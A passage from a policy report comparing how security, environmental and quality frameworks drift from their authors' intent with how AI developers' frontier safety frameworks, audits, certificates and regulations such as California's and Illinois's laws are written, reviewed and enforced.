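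Either condition is enough, so the threshold now applies whichever account is right. The difference matters for the August report because, if Anthropic could already have observed enough of a speed-up by then, it should have declared the threshold met months earlier. METR's estimate doesn't prove that it could, because the measurement was for October and faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast progress in research as a whole.

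Including expectations in the threshold is sensible because a company that waits until it can measure a dangerous change may have too little time to prepare. OpenAI would have avoided some trouble by using a similar rule for autonomy. But only the company knows what it expects, so it could delay the declaration by being optimistic, and no one could later prove that it had expected something else.

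An outside reviewer with access to internal data can at least compare the company's stated expectations with its records. METR did this, and its criticism suggests that outside review of Risk Reports can be more than a formality. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check much of METR's conclusion for themselves.

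Liability can make companies disclose more as well as make them vaguer. Investors can sue over false or incomplete statements in a filing like this one, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose a risk. The same pressure encourages lawyers to word the disclosure carefully, and a statement about what the company expects is harder to disprove than one about what it has observed.

### How frameworks and companies score

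Several groups of researchers have graded the contents of frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

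These scores depend on the choice of criteria, and a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company manages 35% of its risks. The 52% is more informative because it shows that companies could improve considerably just by borrowing from one another, and that even the best parts of all the frameworks combined fell well short of what the researchers expected.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) worked out which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. One reason for their main conclusion, stated in the title, is that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. This is a fair point about what the text guarantees, but a company can do more than that. OpenAI also deliberately limited the framework to the most severe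 harms, so leaving out many items in a general catalogue isn't necessarily a failing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, used a rubric based on eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023. It scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those promises. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

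A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence; the company may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures private, which may partly explain the result. The study also covers the White House commitments, not the companies' own frameworks. Still, it shows how little outsiders can confirm from public documents alone, and they face the same difficulty with a framework that depends on internal tests.

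### Options for an outside review

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its framework, and they describe three levels of ambition for this review. They distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company with a weak framework could pass the first kind of review every year.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
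|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organization charts and similar | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
| Method | Use the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of controls | Turn it into a detailed list of controls |
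| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much the level of review matters. A minimalist reviewer could have confirmed that OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group and a published framework, then accepted the company's interpretation of the disputed clause. The public would have learned only that a review had happened, and could easily have been falsely reassured.

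A more ambitious reviewer would have had to turn the clause into a control, such as "a misalignment report exists for every High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use". Someone at OpenAI would then have had to say whether autonomy was a condition, ideally months before the release. A list of controls also brings back the risk of checklist drift, where staff may come to care more about whether the report exists than what it says. Homewood and colleagues mention the alternative of rating how mature each of the company's processes is, though a well-run process can still rely on a poor test.

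Reviews take up senior staff's time, and some of the expense is the same whatever the company's size, so small developers may not be able to afford them. Reviewers also see sensitive information, which they could misuse. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They suggest vetting reviewers, tracking which files they read and limiting each person's access.

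In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

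The Illinois auditors will check whether each company complies with its own framework. These audits should expose missed tests and absent safeguards if the auditors see internal records and do more than the firms in the Delve affair allegedly did. But they also give companies another reason to prefer loose wording, since an auditor would find it hard to fail a company that promised only to do what it considers appropriate. Developers have until 2028 to decide how specific to make the text that will be audited.

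## Why the cases resemble each other and where they differ

In all six cases, organizations or their customers used a framework in a way that its author hadn't intended or no longer recommended. The cases differ in why this happened and in the quality of the evidence.

| Case | What the author said | What implementers did | Who demanded it | How long it lasted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
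| Password expiry | NIST advised against it from 2017, BSI from 2020 | About 45% of surveyed German companies still had it in 2023 | Often nobody; sometimes auditors, customers or official rules | At least three years after BSI's change | Fairly strong: repeated surveys, but of volunteers |
| Old versions in contracts | The US Defense Department dropped its three-pass disk wipe; NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 | Some buyers still ask for the wipe; defence contractors still follow Revision 2 | Buyers for the wipe, the department for Revision 2 | 19 years since the department stopped approving overwriting to release classified drives; over two and a half years for Revision 2 | Strong on the rules, weak on how many buyers ask for the wipe |
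| Security audits | Standards set minimum controls; SOC 2 requires independent testing | Some auditors went line by line; some allegedly signed conclusions that Delve had written | Customers, regulators and the card industry | Unknown | Strong on gaps in two standards; Delve denies the allegations |
| NIST's AI framework | It is voluntary and not a checklist | Mostly unknown; vendors advertised editions that don't exist | Texas offers legal protection for following a related profile | Since 2023 | Weak on what companies do |
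| ISO/IEC 42001 | It covers a company's management of AI, not its products | Companies get certificates, which buyers may take as proof about a product | Some buyers | Since late 2023 | Strong on what the standard covers, almost none on results |
| Developers' own frameworks | Dangerous capabilities require safeguards | OpenAI probably skipped one; Anthropic moved some of the strictest into recommendations for the industry | California and, less directly, the EU | Legally binding in California since January 2026 | Good on the texts, weak on internal practice |

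Only the first two rows involve a practice or edition that people kept using after its author had dropped it. Password expiry is also the only case in which researchers measured what organizations did before and after the advice changed. Security is therefore the best place to test explanations for the pattern. The AI cases are too recent to show much more than whether an explanation is plausible or fits badly.

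### Structures adopted for appearance

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A structure that looks rational and modern brings legitimacy and resources, but following it closely might disrupt the work. Organizations therefore keep the structure and let their actual work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a company might set up an AI risk committee because customers ask for one, while its engineers go on releasing products as before.

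Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing encourages organizations to build control systems that are easy to audit. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it.

The Delve affair fits this explanation best. The whistleblower's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies to get a report, and many buyers never opened it. Both the company and the buyers got what they needed from the report without examining the security it was supposed to describe.

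Password expiry is a poor example of decoupling, in which a company's policy would require password changes but nobody would enforce them. Most of the German companies that kept expiry apparently did enforce this outdated policy, and the reason they gave most often was security. Defence contractors don't follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171 for appearance either, since their contracts require it.

Decoupling can also mean that practice is better than the paperwork. Most of the American security professionals whom Stevens and colleagues surveyed said their organizations did more than compliance required. An outsider who knows only that practice and paperwork differ can't tell which is better.

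### What happened to pollution under Responsible Care

To test for decoupling, researchers need a measure of practice that doesn't come from the organization's compliance documents. Pollution offers one.

The American chemical industry's trade association created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Accidents such as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment.

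King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

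Companies with dirtier facilities than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this second test was based only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement and weaker evidence that membership slowed it down.

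The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and that the study didn't measure other aims of the codes, such as preventing accidents.

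The industry replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. This doesn't answer the findings about the 1990s, but it suggests that the industry had come to see self-assessment as a weakness.

The companies bound by Responsible Care also controlled its rules, as AI developers do with their own frameworks. Like NIST's frameworks, Responsible Care left each company to set its own targets. But chemical companies knew roughly how to measure and reduce their emissions, while AI developers are less sure how to measure the dangers their frameworks address. If anything, this uncertainty should make decoupling easier in AI.

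### Certified companies that did improve

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, adds the outside audit that Responsible Care lacked. Research from 2011 found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities overall. Facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better than comparable uncertified ones, but facilities could evidently pass the audit with poor implementation, and those that did performed no better.

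Boiral (2007) found something similar in a case study of nine organizations certified under ISO 14001. Each adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints, and what managers said about the system didn't always match how people behaved. This helps explain how two companies with the same certificate can perform so differently, though nine organizations are too few to show how common the pattern is.

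Customers have some influence over how fully their suppliers comply with a standard. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how fully to comply based on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected, and the companies' own abilities. This fits the case of the Delve customer that lost deals because some buyers asked for a penetration test. Suppliers have little reason to do more than obtain a certificate if buyers only ask whether they have one.

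The best evidence for certification concerns ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared companies in California that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not.

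Matching can't fully rule out that ambitious managers both sought certification and made their companies grow. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that certificates are only for show.

ISO 9001 may have done better because its benefits go largely to the company that adopts it. A company with fewer defects keeps more customers, but it gains little from polluting a river less unless somebody penalizes pollution. If so, ISO/IEC 42001 should do more to reduce faults that lose a supplier customers than faults that hurt outsiders, such as a family wrongly refused rent support by software the city chose. This explanation is a guess, because the studies measured different outcomes in different industries, but researchers could test it.

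### Claims that experience can't refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because luck may be the only reason nobody has broken in.

A single break-in at a company that uses password expiry refutes the claim that expiry is enough to keep a system secure. Refuting the claim that expiry is necessary would require a system that is secure without it, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. If a company drops expiry and has no break-ins for ten years, a defender of the rule can still answer that an attack may come later.

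People therefore have reasons to add measures when new attacks appear, but never have a conclusive reason from experience to remove one. Herley calls this a ratchet. In slides for a 2016 talk, he calculated how much someone with 100 accounts would have to memorize to follow two common rules, using strong random passwords and never reusing them. At 40 bits each, the passwords come to 4,000 bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account adds another 524. That is like memorizing 1,361 digits of pi. Almost nobody can follow both rules without software, even though each sounds reasonable on its own.

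The three-pass disk wipe fits this account well. Nobody can prove that one pass would prevent every laboratory from recovering the data, so a cautious buyer can always justify asking for three.

NIST and BSI nevertheless withdrew password expiry without having to show that companies that didn't use it were secure. The North Carolina researchers had tested the more modest claim that expiry locks out an attacker who knows the old password, and found that it often didn't. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's post about Herley's paper (2016) objected similarly that security is a matter of degree and that systems can still be compared. Herley's argument is strongest against claims that a measure is "necessary". It applies less to a claim that a measure reduces break-ins by a certain amount, because evidence can count against that claim.

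AI developers' frameworks don't fit the ratchet pattern, in which safety measures stay in place because nobody can prove them unnecessary. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, and Anthropic stopped promising to apply some of its strictest safeguards unilaterally, though nobody had proved these measures unnecessary. A measure that can't be shown to be useless will still last only if the people in charge have a reason to keep it.

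### Who gets the blame and who pays

A security manager who removes a control may get the blame if a breach follows, while other people bear most of the burden of keeping it. If a company's 10,000 employees change their passwords four times a year, and each change takes an average of five minutes, including occasional calls to the help desk, they spend about 3,300 hours a year on it. That is roughly two full-time jobs, but it appears in nobody's budget. If the manager drops the rule and an attacker then uses an old password, people will know that the manager made that decision.

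This would explain why some German companies kept password expiry even though their security staff knew the advice had changed. The surveys contain only hints of this motive, such as the respondent who still had to convince an auditor. People may be reluctant to admit to a researcher that they fear blame, so someone who gives an answer like "gives some security" may be sincere or may be hiding that fear.

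The US Defense Department's handling of SP 800-171 fits the pattern less well, because the department had a better reason than fear of blame for keeping Revision 2. But contractors bear much of the burden of the delay, which may have made it easier for the department to leave the deviation without an end date.

Blame can also discourage people from adding a control, which is partly how the power grid expert explained companies' reluctance to use central log servers. A manager who mainly fears an inspector may want fewer controls than one who fears a breach.

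AI developers face the opposite incentives. A developer that delays a model to build safeguards loses sales, but if it releases a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. We would therefore expect AI developers to build too few safeguards, by the same reasoning that leads us to expect too many old controls in office security. Legal penalties and bad publicity give developers a reason to build more, though California's penalties are small for companies of this size.

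### What auditors can afford to check

An auditor can usually read a document in much less time than it takes to test a result. In the earlier example of a program that helps city housing offices, the auditor could review the record of the company's tests in under an hour. Measuring how often the program wrongly refuses families who qualify would take much longer. If the true rate is about 2%, an auditor would need around 750 applications from qualifying families to estimate it to within one percentage point. If a caseworker needed 20 minutes to decide each one correctly, the work would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks full-time.

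This explains much of what went wrong with security audits, and why a certificate for managing AI provides so little information about a particular AI product. It also helps explain why password expiry lasted. An auditor can confirm an expiry rule from a single screenshot, but would need to understand a company's network to judge whether it can detect stolen passwords. Companies that followed BSI's advice to replace expiry with detection therefore took on a control that was harder to prove.

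Some certificates, such as those for encryption modules, rest on tests of the product, so the low cost of paperwork can't be the whole explanation. A certificate based on product tests covers only the version tested. One based only on an audit of the company's procedures can remain valid for new versions, but the buyer learns less from it about each version.

Testing a result helps only if the test can detect the failure. The three-pass wipe ended with a check of the disk's contents, but on a solid-state drive that check could miss old data.

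No single explanation covers all six cases. The cost of checking compliance applies to the most cases, and it makes decoupling easier because a company can pass a cheap audit without changing much. Blame and unfalsifiable claims better explain why people keep old security controls in good faith. A government order is enough by itself to explain the case of Revision 2 of SP 800-171.

### How far AI could advance during one certificate

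BSI changed its password advice about ten years after the North Carolina study, and three years later some German companies still had not adopted the change. If they didn't qualify for BSI's exception, the total revision lag was at least 13 years. The old rule was still meaningful after that delay because people were still choosing and editing passwords in much the same way.

AI changes faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and they count a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

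If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over *L* months. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts 36 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, so tasks could be about a thousand times as long at the end of the certificate as at the start. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the last column shows.

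| Interval | Months | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's grace period, or the longest gap between framework reviews in California | 12 | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| NIST's revision of its AI framework, from the White House's order to early December 2026 | 16 | About 22 times | About 5 times |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 36 | About 1,000 times | 32 times |

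These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Public models can now complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so a thousandfold increase would mean tasks that take nearly 14 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold for that long, or how anyone would test a model on such a task. The pace has been fairly steady recently, though. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped develop the measure wrote that task length had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

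The same researcher warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Task length doesn't measure how long an AI system can work unsupervised or how much risk it poses. Risk also depends on what the model can reach, who uses it and which safeguards are in place, so a model that can finish a task a thousand times longer isn't a thousand times more dangerous. The housing program might even make fewer mistakes with a newer model.

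The calculation matters more for the tests behind a certificate than for the certificate itself. Requiring a named manager to approve each release can stay sensible however capable the models become, but a test in which staff must ask the program 200 times for an applicant's email address may become useless once the program can also search files and send messages. The yearly surveillance audit reduces the problem, but the auditor may not look at the test, and at the pace METR reports, the length of tasks models can complete would still grow tenfold between visits.

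### What is different about AI

King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because American law required factories to report their emissions every year. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of how often systems leak private data or wrongly refuse people, so researchers would struggle to tell whether companies that follow a framework do any better than companies that don't.

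Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let more people debate the evidence, but it might not have settled the disagreement.

Herley's asymmetry also applies to tests of what AI models can do, though for a different reason than with passwords. If a model completes an attack in a test, it has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out a High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. An author who wants to drop an AI safeguard because models lack a dangerous capability will therefore seldom have evidence as direct as the North Carolina study.

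The speed of AI development makes this worse. NIST advised against password expiry seven years after that study, when the study was still relevant. If an AI framework's author waited seven years for good evidence, the framework would describe models that most people had stopped using. Revising every few months avoids that problem, but it means acting on weaker evidence and giving implementers less time to adapt.

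Developers that write their own frameworks see test results before anyone else and can correct a bad rule in days, while defence contractors have waited years for permission to use a new edition. But a developer can remove a good rule just as quickly, and has a commercial reason to do so when the rule becomes expensive.

King and Lenox contrast chemical companies, which had a similar conflict of interest, with the operators of American nuclear power plants. The nuclear industry also set up a body to regulate itself, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry had few companies and little price competition, and the regulator could act when pressure from the institute failed.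 The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely, and California can penalize them for breaking their frameworks but cannot reject a weak one.

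## What authors of AI frameworks can do

Framework authors choose the wording, decide when to revise it, and can specify what counts as evidence that a company follows the framework. They can rarely fine a company for misusing it, and they can't stop a buyer from misreading a certificate. Organizations that write security guidance have already tried most of the measures available to AI framework authors, but few have checked whether those measures worked.

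### Forbidding an outdated practice by name

If an author deletes old advice without comment, people who learned it from an earlier edition may never notice. The US Defense Department removed the disk-wiping table from its manual at least six years before it told contractors that they could no longer release classified drives after overwriting them. An explicit ban, such as NIST's "SHALL NOT" rule on password expiry, gives employees something to show an auditor who still expects the old practice.

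OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, put a similar ban into version 4 of its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). Under one requirement, *No periodic credential rotation or password history requirements*, which applies at all three of the standard's levels, assessors must verify that an application doesn't force people to change passwords periodically. An assessor who works through ASVS line by line will therefore object to password expiry, so even checklist use does some good here.

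A ban works better when people have an easy replacement. Researchers knew by 2008 that MD5, a method of scrambling stored passwords, was broken, but Gerlitz and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which over 20% of freelance developers still used it. The move to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, went better. In 2015, when a web standards group urged sites to switch, about 32% of the pages Firefox users visited supported HTTPS. By 2022, nearly 80% of web servers did. These figures measure different things, so they show the growth only roughly. Site owners had help because a new organization, Let's Encrypt, gave them the necessary certificates for free. German companies had no comparable help when BSI told them to replace password expiry with detection.

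AI framework authors will rarely have such clear evidence against a practice. They could still forbid a few plainly inadequate practices, such as testing privacy only by asking a model directly for private information.

### New names for CVSS scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A vendor normally publishes a base score, which assumes that attackers have a working way to exploit the flaw and that the customer has no special protection. Only three to five percent of catalogued flaws have known exploits, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS. FIRST expects customers to adjust the base score for current threats and for their own systems.

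Many organizations fix security flaws in order of their CVSS base score, as if severity were the same as risk. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* warned against this in a section titled "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". To reinforce the warning, version 4.0, from late 2023, gives scores names that show what information they include. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), a score based only on the vendor's information is called CVSS-B. Adding threat information makes it CVSS-BT, adding the customer's environment makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both makes it CVSS-BTE. FIRST asks people to use these labels wherever they display a score.

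The labels matter because the adjustments can change a decision. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in a network device has a base score of 9.3, which counts as critical. If a firewall protects the device, the score falls to 8.7, which counts as high. FIRST recommends checking that the protection works before lowering the score, but a company facing a strict deadline for critical flaws has an incentive to judge its own protection favorably. A label such as CVSS-BE at least lets an auditor see that someone adjusted the score.

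There is little sign that the new names changed practice. Garrity's *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About* found that only 25.9% of the 43,002 flaws published in 2025, as of about three weeks before the end of the year, had a version 4 score. NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had each scored more than 7,000 flaws without using version 4. Garrity works for a company that sells such data, but the count uses public records. It measures only whether a version 4 score existed, so the share of people who display the correct label could be even lower.

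Partial adoption of version 4 created a new risk of misreading. Readers could conclude that software was getting safer because the share of flaws rated critical or high looked lower. Garrity traced most of the difference to a single database, VulDB, which supplied 49% of the version 4 scores and consistently recorded no effect on connected systems.

Root Evidence's *CVSS V4 vs V3* attributes the slow change to the calculator, which still produces a base score when the user enters nothing else. Vendors of scanning tools use that number and spare their customers the extra work. The company argues that users do what the tool allows rather than what the guidance recommends, so it proposes that the next version not calculate a score without information about threats or the environment. That would prevent the misuse, but Root Evidence suspects it might also lead people to stay with an old version.

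Federal agencies are changing their practice for another reason. CVSS scores had driven their priorities for years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. In June 2026 CISA ordered them to rank flaws by four questions instead, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited?
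- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency has to work out only the first. Most authors can't issue binding orders, but they can copy this part of CISA's approach by making a framework nearly as easy to use correctly as incorrectly.

### Giving people a different document

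OWASP is best known for its Top 10, a short list of the most serious kinds of flaw in web applications. It calls the list an awareness document and points anyone who needs a standard to ASVS. FIRST asked people to do more work with the same score, whereas OWASP offers a second document that suits their purpose. ASVS gives assessors specific requirements to verify, while a Top 10 heading such as "broken access control" names a type of problem.

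Nobody seems to have measured whether this advice led many buyers to switch. Researchers could find out by counting how often public tenders cite each document over time. Until then, the main argument for copying OWASP is that people who need a list for a contract will make one from whatever is available. NIST warns readers that its AI framework isn't a checklist, but it offers nothing designed to help a city compare five suppliers.

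### The OCC's illustrative controls

In its November 2026 guide for bank examiners, the OCC tried to keep its suggestions about AI from becoming requirements. It calls its considerations and its method of sorting AI systems by risk "illustrative", and describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with the guide.

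Banks will probably read the OCC's guide anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) repeats that the guide creates no enforceable standards, then tells banks that the guide gives insight into what examiners may consider. A compliance officer who follows this sensible legal advice might prepare a file on each of the guide's sixteen components, turning them into a checklist that nobody at the OCC asked for.

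The OCC states that banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning how much AI risk they are willing to accept. But in Morrison Foerster's summary, the governance component includes the suggestion that a bank's board "may establish an SI risk appetite". A bank that works from the list of components could define one even though the OCC says it doesn't have to.

According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC has had to correct misinterpretations of its guidance before, confirming that small banks didn't need to validate their financial models every year. Softer wording has drawbacks too. When regulators revised that guidance in April 2026, they left generative AI out of its scope, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized them for leaving bankers to sort out many AI questions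 themselves. If the November guide leaves banks unsure what is enough, they may do everything on the list to be safe.

Calling the suggested controls "illustrative" will help only if examiners treat them as examples. The OCC could check this by counting, in a sample of examination reports, how often an examiner criticized a bank just for lacking one of them.

### Dates, change logs and corrections

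Some upkeep measures take little effort, such as including the year in a document's number. NIST numbered its November 2026 draft on attacks against AI systems SP 2400-102e2026, so anyone who sees the number in a contract in 2030 will know the text is four years old. But the year doesn't show whether a newer edition exists, and a contract writer who copies the full number may create a static reference by accident.

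*Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, gives each rule its own change log and names the rule's audience. FedRAMP published the rules on 24 June, let providers adopt them from 4 July, and makes them mandatory on 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers get about eight and a half months, less than the year Ohio allows, but they know when the old rules end, unlike the defence contractors still using Revision 2 of SP 800-171.

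Some of the rules are for the agencies that rely on FedRAMP's approvals. FedRAMP recommends, for example, that agencies normally review only flaws above a certain level of impact that are overdue or that the provider has decided to accept. FIRST's CVSS user guide also has advice for auditors and regulators. AI frameworks need this kind of guidance even more than security frameworks do, because few buyers can judge the technical evidence. With a single page of guidance, a city could see what a supplier's claim covers and which two or three records to request.

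Authors need to maintain even the notices that warn readers a page is out of date. FedRAMP was right to keep an old set of indicators online with a prominent notice. But the notice in *Key Security Indicators* (2025) gives September 2026 as the end of a pilot, a year later than FedRAMP's own account of the pilot. The notice also gives participants up to 12 months to adopt newer standards, so a reader who counted from the wrong date could be a year late.

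Crosswalks, which link the requirements in one document to related entries in another, need similar care. FedRAMP updated the links between its rules and NIST's catalogue of controls in October 2026 and recorded each change. OWASP's requirement against password expiry, however, cites a section of NIST's guideline that NIST has since replaced. It also cites entry 263 in CWE, a public list of software weaknesses, and that entry concerns passwords that expire too slowly. A program that matched documents by number would link the requirement to nearly opposite advice.

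A framework's author also needs a channel through which people can report mistakes. Researchers who found defects in American security standards could not get one from the IRS. A comment period, like the one on NIST's draft until 18 December 2026, covers a text only before it is final. With a permanent channel, the author would publish each report and promise a reply by a certain date, which requires enough staff. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity scores to the national database of software flaws because it couldn't keep up with submissions, and predicts that AI tools will send many more. AI could flood a channel for framework defects too, so the form might have to ask for the exact clause and an example of the harm.

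Giving a clause a fixed expiry date is riskier than setting a review date by which the author must confirm, revise or withdraw it. An expiry date pressures the author to act, but an author as slow as NIST has been with its AI framework could miss it and leave implementers with nothing to follow. A review date adds almost as much pressure, and people can still use the old text with caution if the author is late.

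### Continuous checks in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has also changed what it accepts as evidence. Under its older process, a provider writes a security plan, often more than 800 pages long, and an independent assessor reviews it once a year. In March 2025 the government launched FedRAMP 20x, which uses a short list of security indicators and asks providers to check most of them automatically. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) counts 51 checks in the first version, while Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* gives 323 controls for the older process.

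One of the 51 requires providers to limit traffic into and out of every part of their system. A program can test this every hour by querying the cloud platform for its current settings. If an engineer opens a connection by mistake, the record shows it the same day instead of at the next audit. But another reads only "Have denial of service protection", which providers can meet with a token answer as easily as anything in NIST's frameworks.

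In the first pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and had time to review 13. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that some submissions were extremely good and others were "terribly confusing". It also says that assessors would have to abandon their control-by-control method. A second pilot, with stricter entry conditions, drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP concluded that the approach freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". It found that reviews went faster when providers defined in advance what would count as a failure. It also found that assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

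These are the programme's judgements of itself. Teuscher, who led several submissions and used to work for a compliance vendor, is also positive and reports that one or two full-time engineers were enough. The two accounts disagree about reusing existing assessments such as SOC 2. FedRAMP found that no participant was interested, but Teuscher's team reused evidence from earlier audits and called the results extremely successful. The pilots show that continuous checking is feasible and perhaps cheaper. They do not yet show that it makes services safer, because neither account compares security breaches under the old and new processes.

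People have also carried over old habits. Elevate Consult noticed that organizations mainly trying to satisfy an outside requirement gave thinner, more formulaic answers. The audit firm Schellman reports that most providers are only partly automated, so assessors must write long explanations of what the automated checks cover.

For AI, continuous checks would work well on some questions and badly on others. A program can confirm every hour which model a company is running and whether it keeps logs, but it can't check whether the housing program described earlier was right to refuse a family unless someone already knows the right answer. A city could pay caseworkers once to decide 750 test applications, which would take about 250 hours, and then test every new version of the housing program on them overnight. The developer might tune the program to those cases, so the city would have to replace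 some of them regularly. Replacing 75 each quarter would take 25 hours.

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. But buyers care about more than security, and the housing program could be perfectly secure and still reject people it should accept.

### Control over who may certify

Better evidence helps little if anyone can sign an assessment report. FedRAMP relies on accredited assessors, and ISO/IEC 42006 now sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. NIST does not certify anyone, so it has little power over a company that sells "NIST AI RMF certification".

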